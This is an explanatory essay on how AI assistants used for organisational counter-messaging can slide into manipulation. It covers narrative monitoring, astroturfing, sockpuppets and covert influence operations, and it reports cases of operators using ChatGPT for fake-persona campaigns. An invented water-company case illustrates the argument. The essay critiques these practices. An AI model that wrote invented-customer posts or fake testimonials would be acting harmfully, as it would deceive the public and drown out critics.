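# Where defensive counter-messaging ends and manipulation begins for AI assistants

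## What organisations ask for, and the terms needed to judge it

Counter-messaging is communication meant to answer or pre-empt claims against an organisation or its position. Examples include a tax office correcting a rumour about a new tax and a charity replying to a hostile newspaper column. Press officers and public relations agencies used to do this work themselves, but they now give part of it to AI assistants, general-purpose models such as Claude or ChatGPT that draft, analyse or act on a user's instructions. AI developers, the companies that train these models, also set the rules for their use.

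A client organisation (the company, public body or campaign group for which the assistant works) may simply ask the assistant to "monitor and preempt hostile narratives about us". That request covers half a dozen jobs. Some are plain rebuttal, while others deceive the public or make critics harder to hear, but they all require the same skills. For example, the assistant could write the same twenty short posts praising the local tap water whether the water company planned to publish them under its own name or under twenty invented ones.

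### The work behind the request

*RESIST 3*, Pamment's guide for British government communicators, sets out six steps: recognise false or misleading material, monitor for it, turn the findings into a briefing, rank the problems, respond, and measure the result. *Narrative Risk Monitoring*, by Pulsar, a firm that sells monitoring software, offers corporate public relations teams a similar routine of monitoring, scoring and responding.

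One of Pamment's cases shows the whole routine. When Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, cracked down on businesses that sold used goods online, a false story spread that people selling their own second-hand things would owe a "side hustle tax". The authority's digital team noticed the spike through an early-warning system built on two commercial AI products, with automatic alerts for key journalists, newspapers and influencers. The team rebutted the story on social media, asked newspapers for corrections, published a myth-busting video and a guidance page, and worked with influencers on TikTok and Reddit, where the authority had no presence of its own. Its first post drew more than a million views, and Martin Lewis, a well-known financial journalist, shared the material. This shows that the material reached many people, but not how many changed their minds.

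Collecting and sorting material in such a case is called narrative monitoring. An organisation gathers what people say about it in public to see which claims are spreading. Pamment reminds British officials that surveillance and data-protection law bear on this work, and that it is often more appropriate to follow hashtags, keywords and media outlets than individuals. The tax authority's alerts for key journalists suggest that in practice monitoring easily narrows to individuals.

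A large collection of posts is of little use until someone extracts the claims the posts make. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to do this for about 600,000 tweets on the 2020 US presidential election and 574,000 on the 2022 football World Cup. They grouped the tweets by meaning and by the community of users who had posted them, drew 30 from each group, and had the model list the claims in each batch. Batching gives the model context. A tweet that Trump "only became racist" on winning office reads as an accusation by itself, but as sarcasm beside other tweets from his supporters. The election tweets yielded 15,871 claims. Many repeated the same claim in different words, and automatic clustering followed by manual review reduced the list to 594. Chausson and Ross count both "the election was stolen" and "Joe Biden won the election" as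 claims, so a catalogue of this kind records what people assert without judging who is right.

Somebody then has to judge whether a claim is spreading and whether it is false, which are largely separate questions. Measuring spread mostly means counting over time. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (Farr, Prochaska and colleagues, 2026) models how narratives emerge and change without needing anyone to label them beforehand. Judging truth takes more work. Pamment separates misinformation (false, but shared without intent to mislead) from disinformation (false, and shared in order to deceive) and malinformation (true or partly true material twisted so that it misleads). A plain statement of opinion is none of these, and officials should not treat it as one. Pamment also has officials mark each finding with high, medium or low confidence, since a team can be sure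 that a post is false and have little idea who is behind it. It may be better not to respond even to a false claim that is spreading, because a public rebuttal can expose more people to it.

If the organisation decides to answer, an assistant can write replies quickly and in bulk. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes cooperating AI agents that write pro-Ukrainian replies to Russian claims. Generator agents draft replies of no more than 35 words, each using an assigned rhetorical technique and style. A mediator agent then works through lists of good and bad points under the headings of persuasiveness, emotional engagement and shareability, with no heading for accuracy.

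An honest campaign most easily becomes dishonest when it chooses who will deliver its answer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) cites studies in the rural United States in which friends and family, community organisations, religious leaders and medical professionals answered COVID-19 rumours most effectively. It also recounts the failure of Think Again, Turn Away, a US State Department campaign against the Islamic State, which critics thought too visibly American to be credible. Volunteer groups do better, though open official support can reduce their credibility. Pamment likewise advises officials to consider whether a rebuttal should come from the government or from a "trusted voice". None of this is advice to deceive anyone, but it gives a client who cares only about effectiveness a reason to hide its involvement.

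The remaining job is to get posts corrected or taken down. During the riots in British cities in summer 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology referred posts to social media platforms when it judged the posts likely to break the platforms' terms of service. A company that simply dislikes what a customer wrote can use the same reporting form.

An agent is an assistant that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. It can now collect posts, sort and count them, check claims against public documents, draft replies in many different voices and, with the right logins, publish them and fill in complaint forms. Parts of this are already on sale. Pulsar's *Narrative Attacks and Narrative Risk* advertises an agent that scores a story by its volume, visibility and velocity and rates it on a scale from "Calm" to "Crisis". For the publishing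 step, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of fake personas who had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

Most limits on what an agent can do come from outside the software. It cannot confirm a fact recorded only in the client's files unless the client shares them. It can write to a local doctor, but the doctor decides whether to let the client use her name, and the platform decides whether a post stays up.

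### The water company

Suppose a regional water company finds a claim spreading online that its water is poisoning children. The water is safe, but people are also saying, correctly, that the company published its test results late. A cluster of fake accounts is repeating both claims, and so are real customers, some of them frightened parents. The company does not know who runs the fake accounts. Its communications director asks an assistant to monitor and preempt hostile narratives about the company.

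This invented case is useful because almost every term in this field applies to something the company might do or something others may be doing to it.

The company is engaging in counter-messaging if it publishes its readings under its own name and explains what they mean. The Carnegie Endowment defines the term more narrowly, as truthful campaigns that compete with disinformation through story and emotion as well as fact. It concedes that such campaigns are in a sense no different from ordinary political communication. A client who asks for counter-messaging may not have the requirement of truthfulness in mind.

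Prebunking means warning an audience about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. For example, an election office that expects false attacks on postal voting might explain beforehand how it checks the ballots. The word "preempt" in the director's request could mean this, or it could mean getting ahead of the true story about the late results so that nobody pays attention to it.

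Astroturfing makes an organised or paid campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. The name plays on a brand of artificial grass and goes back to 1985, when the US senator Lloyd Bentsen used it to describe a flood of letters and postcards supporting the insurance industry's preferred legislation. *Explaining astroturfing* (Rijo, 2026) gives a later example. In the 1990s, the tobacco company Philip Morris funded a National Smokers Alliance whose mailings and phone banks passed for spontaneous protest by smokers. Rijo points out that such a campaign can deceive people by hiding its sponsor even if its message is true.

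A sockpuppet is an account whose operator poses as someone else. For example, a press officer at the water company might post as "Katie, mum of two" about how good the water tastes.

When many such accounts work together, platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the phrase for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. An example would be forty invented residents who all post the poisoning claim within an hour, on one operator's instructions. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies whatever the content, so it would also cover forty invented residents who defended the company with accurate test results.

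An influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinions or decisions. It is covert when the people behind it hide who they are or what they want. Some writers use the term only for hidden campaigns. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience, whether or not the message is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case in which operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel while hiding their location.

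Suppression of criticism, finally, means making critics harder to hear instead of answering them. In mass reporting, a group floods a platform with unfounded complaints so that it wrongly removes an account or post. Brigading is coordinated harassment meant to intimidate people into silence. Baseless lawsuits can also suppress criticism. Supporters of the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts in a campaign that Twitter shut down in 2021.

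Goldstein and colleagues were also early to worry that AI would make the covert kinds of work easier. Drawing on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, they judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. Cheaper text would bring in more propagandists and make it affordable to tailor messages to each audience. Investigators had often caught earlier campaigns by their copied and pasted wording, and generated text would remove that clue. They called the exercise speculative and did not claim to know how far the practice would go. Documented cases have followed. Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) reports that influence networks linked to China and Russia had begun using AI tools by 2022, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several covert campaigns whose operators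 used ChatGPT.

### Lies and fair criticism under one name

The water company's mixture of a lie, a fair complaint and a set of impostors is close to the one in a model briefing that Pamment provides for officials to copy. The briefing, about an invented childhood vaccination programme, lists two false claims, about harmful ingredients and concealed trial data, and one it rates as misleading, that the vaccine's developers rushed the testing. In the scenario, recently created accounts with coordinated posting patterns produced 76% of the high-engagement posts. The briefing also describes widespread discussion of whether the health service has the resources to deliver the programme, which is ordinary political debate.

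There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A true claim makes a false one beside it more credible. Parents who learn that the test results came out late, for example, will naturally wonder what the company was hiding. An operator of fake accounts has a strong incentive to pick up a complaint that people already share, and Pamment lists genuine grievances among the things misleading narratives draw on. Real people then repeat what the fake accounts posted, and the fake accounts repeat what real people wrote, until both are posting the same sentence. Pamment's guide also contains a fictional assessment of a local parents' association whose members gang up on opponents, share links to poor-quality news sites and set up a closed group. The fictional official cannot work out whether they are doing this as part of something organised or because they are angry parents.

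The phrase "hostile narrative" hides all these differences, because it describes a story by its effect on the client. *What Is Narrative Intelligence?*, a guide from another monitoring vendor, PeakMetrics, defines narrative intelligence as the ability to detect, decipher and defend against online narratives before they cause financial or reputational harm. Pulsar defines narrative risk as the probability that a developing story will escalate into a reputational crisis. Neither definition depends on whether the story is true, so the story about the late test results is a proper target under both. It may be a more pressing target than the poisoning story, since the company cannot refute it.

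Pamment's guidance for government is more careful and tells communicators never to censor or undermine genuinely held opinions. Yet it still lists damage to a department's reputation among the grounds for giving an information threat medium priority, the level at which a response becomes necessary. An official under pressure could, without noticing, go from countering claims because they mislead the public to countering them because they make the department look bad.

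The director's one line could become a request for a daily count of posts, a page of answers about the test results, a statement from local doctors, fifty comments written as if by satisfied customers, a report to the platform about the fake accounts, or a complaint against the parent who first noticed the delay. Judging these requests means asking who is openly speaking, whether the support is real, whether the content is true and fair, whether it offers reasons, and whether critics can still speak. Which requests may an assistant fulfil, which should it change, and which should it refuse?

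## What makes an attempt to influence people manipulative

A water company could respond to a worried parent's posts by sending her its test results, or by threatening her with a ruinous lawsuit unless she deletes them. Sending the results is rational persuasion because it gives her reasons to weigh, while the threat is coercion because it leaves her no acceptable alternative. Most requests that are difficult for an AI assistant fall between these two, where people start to call the influence manipulative.

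*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulating someone is wrong. Four accounts of what counts as manipulation have wide support, though each fits some cases well and others badly.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but hardly any everyday tactic does this. The definition best fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a hidden "Drink Coke" message makes viewers buy the drink without thinking. Real subliminal advertising is probably far weaker. Someone who exaggerates, flatters or makes another person feel guilty is working through that person's thinking. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence makes it far too broad, because it would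 then include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and a candidate dressing smartly for an interview.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Deciding how much is sufficient requires a moral judgement, so this definition cannot settle a disputed case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a related definition, influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason.

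*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which changes a person's decision in a way that they do not notice and could not easily discover. The paper illustrates this with two stories about a martini lover who ought not to drink. In the first, friends put the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so the bad decision is her own. In the second, friends who want her to stay sober secretly agree to share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She decides not to drink, as she herself thinks she should. The paper still counts this as manipulation, because she acted on her friends' plan without knowing there was one.

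An influence can be open even if nobody explains its psychology. Smokers understand that health officials print frightening pictures on cigarette packets to put them off. But if they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes online manipulation as targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Narrative monitoring that picked out the most frightened parents would supply knowledge of such weaknesses.

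Open tactics are a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone and a relative who uses guilt hide nothing, yet people call both manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that if targets who see the tactic cannot resist it, it is coercion, and if they can, they have acted on bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition but departs from what most people mean by the word. It also relies heavily on awareness as a defence. De Marco and Douglas (2023) examined nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a canteen. They concluded that a nudge's transparency is at best weakly linked to how easily people can resist it.

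Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that is broader than lying. A manipulator tries to give the target false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters to the decision, or make them feel emotions that don't fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by planting false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and irrational jealousy. An open threat to sulk is a counterexample, because it is manipulative even though the target correctly believes that the sulk is coming. Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief or emotion must be faulty by the manipulator's own standard or by an objective one. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's standard, so a press officer who passes on a wrong figure in good faith has not manipulated anyone.

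Sulks and guilt trips fit the pressure account better. On this view, manipulation pushes harder than argument but less hard than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is unconvinced but intimidated, and takes the drug for the sake of a better relationship. Pressure cannot explain every case, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him when he drops a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicion. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it explains some manipulation.

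Philosophers have not yet agreed on a definition of manipulation that covers both trickery and pressure. Noggle now argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary at all. Michael Klenk defines it by the manipulator's disregard for whether a method shows people real reasons. Klenk's view has some appeal when software does the influencing, because there may be no intent to manipulate behind a particular message. On this view, the AI system for writing pro-Ukrainian replies could be called manipulative because it did not review its drafts for accuracy.

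Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Someone who has to judge a request can do this before the dispute over the definition is settled.

### Two tests for persuaders

A tactic passes the publicity test if it would still work on an audience that knew how it was done. Immanuel Kant applied the test to politics, arguing that a plan that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity treats this as hypothetical publicity, since the planner only has to imagine the announcement. A press officer who posts as "Katie, mum of two" fails the test because readers who knew the truth would ignore her. A page of test results passes because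 it works just as well when everybody knows that the company published it to defend itself.

Passing the publicity test is weaker evidence than failing it. Ivankovic and Engelen (2019) cite findings that nudges can work well even when people know about them, and *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy John Rawls's version of the publicity principle and still be unacceptable. Kant recognised that people with decidedly superior power don't need to hide their plans. For example, a company with expensive lawyers can announce that it will sue every critic, and the announcement will only help it. Rebels fail Kant's test because they have to plot in secret, while a ruler who openly promises to execute their leaders passes.

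The philosopher Sissela Bok also requires persuaders to be willing to justify their methods to an audience of reasonable people. In *The TARES Test*, Baker and Martinson (2001) apply this requirement to a car maker that compared its car's quietness to a glider's. Gliders are noisy, but most people have never flown in one and do not know this. The comparison would probably not work if the car maker announced its purpose, and no reasonable audience would accept the excuse that it was literally true.

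Baker and Martinson wrote their own test for advertising and public relations. Its name comes from the initials of its five parts:

- **Truthfulness of the message.** A message must be truthful as well as literally true. Advertisements for Profile bread implied that it had fewer calories than other breads, but it had the same number per ounce and was merely sliced thinner.
- **Authenticity of the persuader.** Persuaders should believe in what they promote and be willing to support it openly, without hiding behind "the anonymity of a promotional campaign".
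- **Respect for the persuadee.** The appeal should treat people as able to reflect and choose for themselves.
- **Equity of the appeal.** Persuaders should not exploit an audience's ignorance or vulnerability. People should know that someone is trying to persuade them, and they should have room for counterargument.
- **Social responsibility.** Persuaders should consider the common good, including whether competing ideas get a fair hearing or a few well-financed voices dominate.

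Parts of Baker and Martinson's checklist are too strict. A press officer who privately doubts her employer's case can still put it accurately under the company's name, and it is hard to see whom she wrongs. Many of the questions also concern the persuader's motives, which an assistant has little way to inspect. It can more easily check a draft, a list of accounts or a publication plan.

### Five questions for judging a request

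Five narrower questions cover the features that the accounts and tests pick out.

| Question | Where it comes from | How the water company could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker honestly identified? | Hidden influence; authenticity | A press officer poses as a customer |
| Is the support shown real? | Trickery; pressure from an apparent crowd | Fifty invented residents praise the water |
| Is the content true and fair? | Trickery; truthfulness | A history of the tests leaves out the late publication |
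| Does it offer reasons? | Bypassing reason; respect | An advert shows a smiling baby and no results |
| Can critics still speak? | Pressure; equity; social responsibility | Staff file false complaints about a parent's posts |

The question about critics goes beyond what most philosophers mean by manipulation, because a company can silence a critic without changing anyone's mind. Joel Rudinow describes a similar case, in which a malingerer who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. Mass reporting can exploit a platform's rules in the same way, whatever an individual moderator believes.

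A bad answer to one of these questions creates a presumption against the request. Baker and Martinson treat breaches of their principles the same way. Philosophers mostly reject an absolute ban on manipulation. Noggle's entry describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few people would call this wrong on balance, though honest persuasion would be better if it worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists regard manipulative content as intrinsically harmful, because its targets are not in control of their own behaviour. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since much of it just eases social awkwardness. Neither example does much to justify manipulation by the water company, which is defending its own conduct to the public and could do so honestly by publishing its readings under its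 own name.

### A true sentence from fifty invented residents

Suppose the company posts a true sentence, "Our tap water passed every safety test last year", under the names of fifty invented residents. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of the posts.

But readers also notice who is speaking and how many others agree, and rightly so, because fifty neighbours who have each looked into something are better evidence than one company with a reputation to protect. The disguise can therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident is 1.2 times as likely to post the sentence if it is true as if it is false. A single post would move an undecided reader's odds only from even to 1.2 to 1. Fifty posts from residents who had made up their minds independently would multiply the odds by 1.2 fifty times, to about 9,100 to 1. Real neighbours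 are never so independent, but fifty accounts run by one press office are not independent at all, so they deserve no more weight than a single statement from the company.

Readers now falsely believe that fifty local people are satisfied and have no stake in the company's reputation. These beliefs can cause harm even though the sentence is true. A councillor may drop an inquiry into the late results because residents seem content, and a parent who meant to complain may decide that she is alone. Chan (2024), in *Online astroturfing*, argues that astroturfing exploits our natural tendency to conform to the crowd, so its harm can reach much further than the spread of disinformation. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, describe how it makes an organisation's messages appear sincere.

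Theories of manipulation largely agree that this case is manipulative. The posts create false beliefs, hide their source and use the pressure of an apparent crowd, and they would fail if readers knew how the company had produced them. The company can instead publish the same sentence on its own website with a link to the data. An experiment could measure how many minds the fifty accounts would change, but the posts would be an attempt to deceive even if they fooled nobody.

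### Anonymous critics and ghostwriters

Requiring everyone to sign their real name would stop Katie, but it would also silence some of the people with the best reasons to speak.

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published essays urging New Yorkers to support the new US Constitution, and signed them "Publius". Readers could see that this was a pseudonym, so they knew the author's identity was hidden and could judge the arguments on their merits. Sharing one name also made the three men's support look smaller than it was, whereas astroturfing makes support look larger. It does count against them that Hamilton and Madison had been delegates to the convention that drafted the Constitution, an interest that readers might have wanted to know about.

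A dissident under a repressive government has a stronger claim to anonymity. If signing her criticism would send her to prison, the public can only read it unsigned. She tells readers nothing false by withholding her name, and they can treat an unsigned factual claim with caution until someone confirms it. It also matters that the people she criticises can punish her, while she has no such power over them.

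The publicity test needs care here, because revealing her name would defeat her purpose. But she could openly defend the rule that people may withhold their names when the powerful would punish them for speaking. Bok's audience of reasonable people would probably accept that rule, though they would be unlikely to accept one that lets companies pose as their own customers.

This argument justifies withholding a name much better than it justifies inventing a crowd. An unsigned pamphlet leaves readers not knowing who wrote it, whereas fifty fictional citizens mislead them about public opinion. A brutal enough government might excuse even that deception, but it would still be a wrong, outweighed by something more important. Asking whether the apparent support is real therefore distinguishes the pamphleteer from the astroturfer.

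Anonymity can hide an interest. A manager who anonymously praises the water company he works for conceals his job, which is the fact readers most need to judge the praise. An engineer there might instead stay anonymous for safety while revealing that managers withheld test results. A pseudonym can honestly conceal who someone is, but it should not come with a false life story or hide a stake that would change how people read the message.

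Ghostwriting is usually easier to defend. When a minister reads out a speech that an aide drafted, listeners assume that ministers have speechwriters, and the minister is accountable for the content. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on, and the minister's speech does not. An AI assistant that drafts a statement for a company's director is in the same position as the aide. If the director publishes the draft under the name of a local doctor who has never seen it, the doctor's support is invented. If the doctor reads the draft, corrects it and agrees to sign, she has adopted the statement as her own, though readers should know that the company approached her.

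Twenty real customers who each sign the same company-drafted letter are a harder case. Their support may be genuine, but a newspaper editor who receives twenty personal-looking letters will assume they were spontaneous. A line saying that the company supplied the text would correct that impression. If that line would make the letters unpersuasive, they relied on hiding the company's role.

### Frightening facts and advance warnings

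An appeal to emotion isn't manipulative when the emotion fits the facts. If the water really did contain dangerous levels of lead, a doctor's film of a child ill with lead poisoning would frighten parents, and it should. Lee and Cheng, in *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, analysed 826 American antismoking television ads, a genre that often relies on fear, and found that they generally scored highly on Baker and Martinson's principles. The result depends on how the researchers turned broad principles into scores, but it counts against the idea that ethical persuasion has to be unemotional.

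The same film would mislead parents whose water is safe, even if every fact about the sick child were correct. The accounts disagree about whether it would also be manipulative. If a campaign group openly signs the film and parents can see that it is trying to frighten them, Susser and colleagues would say that the group is openly offering a bad reason. On Noggle's 1996 account, the film is manipulative if the group knows that the fear is unwarranted. Under either account, the film fails the test of true and fair content. Selective wording can cause a milder form of this problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate. The figures mean the same thing, and a fair message can give both.

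Prebunking is harder to judge, because it changes how people will hear someone else. In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby examines speakers who make a claim while warning that others will dispute it. In one of his examples, which Butzer (2024) repeats in *Against Evidential Preemption*, the American commentator Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that wages had fallen significantly under President Obama, and then told them how Obama would explain it.

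Begby argues in a book chapter, also called *Evidential Preemption*, that whenever it is rational to believe a speaker's claim, it is also rational to accept the speaker's warning that others will disagree. When the contrary testimony arrives, listeners have already allowed for it, so it can no longer correct their mistakes. Begby calls the exploitative use of this "epistemic grooming", but thinks such warnings can also usefully guide people with limited knowledge. Butzer agrees that the tactic is common but disputes Begby's view of how it should affect what listeners believe. The dispute affects who is at fault. If Begby is right, a parent who dismisses a true report after such a warning may be reasoning well from what the company told her, and the blame lies with the company.

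The company can fairly warn parents that posts about poison in the water are false, and show them the measurements. But its results were late, so if it told parents, "Activists will say our results were late. Don't fall for the smear", it would be unfairly asking them to dismiss a true criticism.

A notice saying only that fake accounts are attacking the company would be accurate, but parents might conclude that anyone who complains about the late results is fake. To be fair, the company has to identify the false claim, give the evidence against it and admit that the complaint about the delay is correct. Without that admission, critics could still post, but the company would have given their neighbours a reason not to listen. The question about critics therefore has to cover whether they get a fair hearing, as well as whether they are free from threats and takedowns.

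## What professional codes, the law and platforms forbid

Public relations bodies had rules against hidden sponsors decades before AI assistants could write press releases. Legislators and social media platforms have since added their own. Trade bodies want to protect their members' reputation, consumer regulators want to protect buyers, and platforms want users to trust what they see, but their rules all forbid inventing supporters. The rules offer much less guidance on messages that are accurate but unfair.

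### Codes for public relations

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) first wrote a code of ethics in 1950. The current version, in PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, requires members to reveal the sponsors of the causes and interests they represent. They must also disclose any financial interest in a client's organisation, check that what they release is accurate and correct their mistakes promptly. The code's examples of improper conduct include running a letter-writing campaign to legislators for an undisclosed interest group, paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings, and declaring a client's product safe without disclosing evidence to the contrary. Under this code, the water company's press officer could truthfully tell parents that the water is safe, but could not hide a bad reading.

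PRSA defines a front group as an organisation set up or named to mislead people about its true mission, and considers helping one improper even where it is legal. PRSA's *Disclosure* (2018), an advisory on how to apply the code, gives the invented example of "Citizens for Tougher Tobacco Laws", which campaigns for lenient state laws that would override stricter local ones. Some of its other examples are less convincing. "Citizens for Justice in the Workplace", which wants a higher minimum wage, has a vague name but hardly a deceptive one. It would matter more whether the public could find out who was funding the group.

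The same advisory treats it as improper for an agency to post favourable comments about a client's good works under a fake identity. The water company's press officer does almost exactly this when she posts as "Katie, mum of two". The advisory also criticises organisations that technically disclose bad news but release it at midnight on a Friday or on an obscure blog. A company that had already published its test results late would harm its own interests by making the explanation hard to find.

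The International Public Relations Association (IPRA) has a shorter code, the *Code of Conduct* (2011), which merged three older ones from 1961, 1965 and 2007. It requires practitioners to be open about their name, their organisation and the interest they represent. They must not create or use an organisation that claims to serve one cause but serves an undisclosed interest. They must take care not to spread false or misleading information, and they must recognise everyone's right to state their case. Of all the duties in these codes, this last one comes closest to addressing whether critics can still speak. IPRA reviewed the code in 2020 and changed nothing.

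Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) sets out broader principles of integrity, competence, transparency and confidentiality, and expects members to meet its standards outside work as well. Its *Code of Conduct* also makes members responsible for ensuring that subordinates and subcontractors follow it, so an agency that hires a freelancer to run sockpuppets cannot put all the blame on the freelancer.

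PRSA published guidance on applying its code to AI in 2023 and revised it in 2025. PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*, by a PRSA board member who worked on the revision, explains that practitioners should disclose AI use when it significantly shapes content, especially if knowing about it could change how people receive the message. Disclosure may be unnecessary when a person has meaningfully shaped the final text. Under the guidance, drafting a press release with AI is ethical if the release is accurate and a person has reviewed it, but AI-generated letters that deceive legislators about public opinion are astroturfing.

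Professionals remain responsible for whatever the software produces. In its account of a webinar on the new guidance, PRSA (2026) quotes panellist Michael Cherenson as saying, "AI is not a moral agent." The older code supports this conclusion, since it forbids members to escape their obligations by passing questionable client work to a non-member. Passing that work to an AI assistant would be a similar evasion.

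### Bell Pottinger and the limits of expulsion

Professional bodies can do little to anyone who ignores them. The best-known attempt to enforce a code came in September 2017, when Britain's Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA) expelled Bell Pottinger, a large London agency. The agency had worked for Oakbay Investments, a company owned by South Africa's Gupta family, who were close to the country's president, Jacob Zuma. Besides ordinary corporate publicity, it ran a campaign about "economic apartheid" and the need for "economic emancipation". The Democratic Alliance, a South African opposition party, complained that the agency had exploited racial divisions on the Guptas' behalf.

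The PRCA opened its investigation on 5 July, heard both sides on 18 August and, after an appeal, made its final ruling on 4 September. It barred Bell Pottinger from reapplying for at least five years. The agency had breached four clauses. One required members to deal fairly and honestly with the public, another required them to take care not to cause offence on grounds such as race, and two concerned the reputation of the agency, the association and the profession. The committee judged the campaign likely to inflame racial discord and did not believe this was unintentional. None of its published findings concerned fake accounts.

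The evidence about fake accounts was mixed. Bell Pottinger hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to review its work, and the firm considered more than 45,000 documents. Bell Pottinger's *Findings of Herbert Smith Freehills Review* (2017) describes one blog and one associated Twitter account, which peaked at about 1,000 followers. The lawyers saw no evidence that the team had used bots or told others to do so. They also found potentially racially divisive material that breached ethical principles, and tactics that might have misled journalists asking about the campaign. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa* (2017) identified dozens of apparently fake Twitter accounts that had amplified the campaign's message. Both findings could be right, because someone else might have run the fake accounts. The lawyers also lacked full cooperation,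 because one member of the team declined a second, more detailed interview.

Bell Pottinger went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 12 September 2017. Clients had already left and its chief executive had resigned, so it is hard to tell how much the expulsion contributed. Such penalties are rare. Burne James (2017), in *Bell Pottinger thrown out of PRCA after 'bringing industry into disrepute'*, noted that this was only the second agency the association had excluded in ten years. An expelled agency can also keep working because, as The Conversation pointed out at the time, anyone can call themselves a public relations practitioner almost anywhere in the world.

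PRSA says in its code that "emphasis on enforcement of the Code has been eliminated", though it can still expel a member who has been sanctioned by a government agency or convicted in court for conduct that breaches the code. The codes are good evidence of what the profession considers wrong, but a communications director who belongs to none of these bodies can ignore them.

### American law on fake and suppressed reviews

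The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has written unusually detailed rules on invented supporters. Its rule on reviews and testimonials was published in August 2024 and took effect on 21 October (FTC, 2024). It defines a consumer review as a customer's evaluation on a website or platform at least partly dedicated to such evaluations, and a testimonial as a promotional message that people are likely to take for a customer's own opinion or experience.

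A business may not create or sell a review or testimonial by someone who does not exist or never used the product. It may not pay for reviews on condition that they are favourable, or for hostile reviews of a competitor. Managers who review their own company must clearly disclose their position. The rule also bans buying fake followers to exaggerate one's importance for commercial purposes. If the water company were American, Katie's posts would probably be illegal testimonials.

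The rule also covers organisations that only appear independent. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the example of trampoline sellers who ran rating websites and presented them as unbiased. A business may own a site that reviews its products, but must not present the site as independent.

In their guidance, FTC staff confirm that public relations and reputation-management firms can also be liable. They advise businesses not to supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for believing that it truthfully describes the person's experience. An assistant asked to write fifty customer testimonials has no such basis unless the client provides what fifty customers said. The rule covers what happened when someone used a product, not whether their praise is sincere, so a customer who privately dislikes the product can still call it wonderful.

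The rule also bars anyone from trying to prevent or remove a review by using physical threats, intimidation, groundless legal threats, or public accusations that they know to be false or make recklessly. According to FTC staff, intimidation can include stalking and character assassination. Businesses may still reply in public, contact an unhappy customer to solve the problem, or threaten a lawsuit if they have legitimate grounds. They may also keep abusive or clearly false reviews off their own websites if they hold favourable reviews to the same standard. But they may not hide negative reviews while implying that the remaining ones represent most or all of those received.

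The parent who first noticed the late test results would have these protections only if her complaint counted as a review, and a post in an ordinary social media feed probably would not. The list of forbidden methods also leaves out mass reporting, because it covers false accusations only when they are public.

The FTC has been slow to enforce the rule. By December 2025, it had alleged a violation in only one case, which focused on false claims about earnings, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies that month, and penalties could reach $53,088 per violation, according to Keller and Heckman, another law firm.

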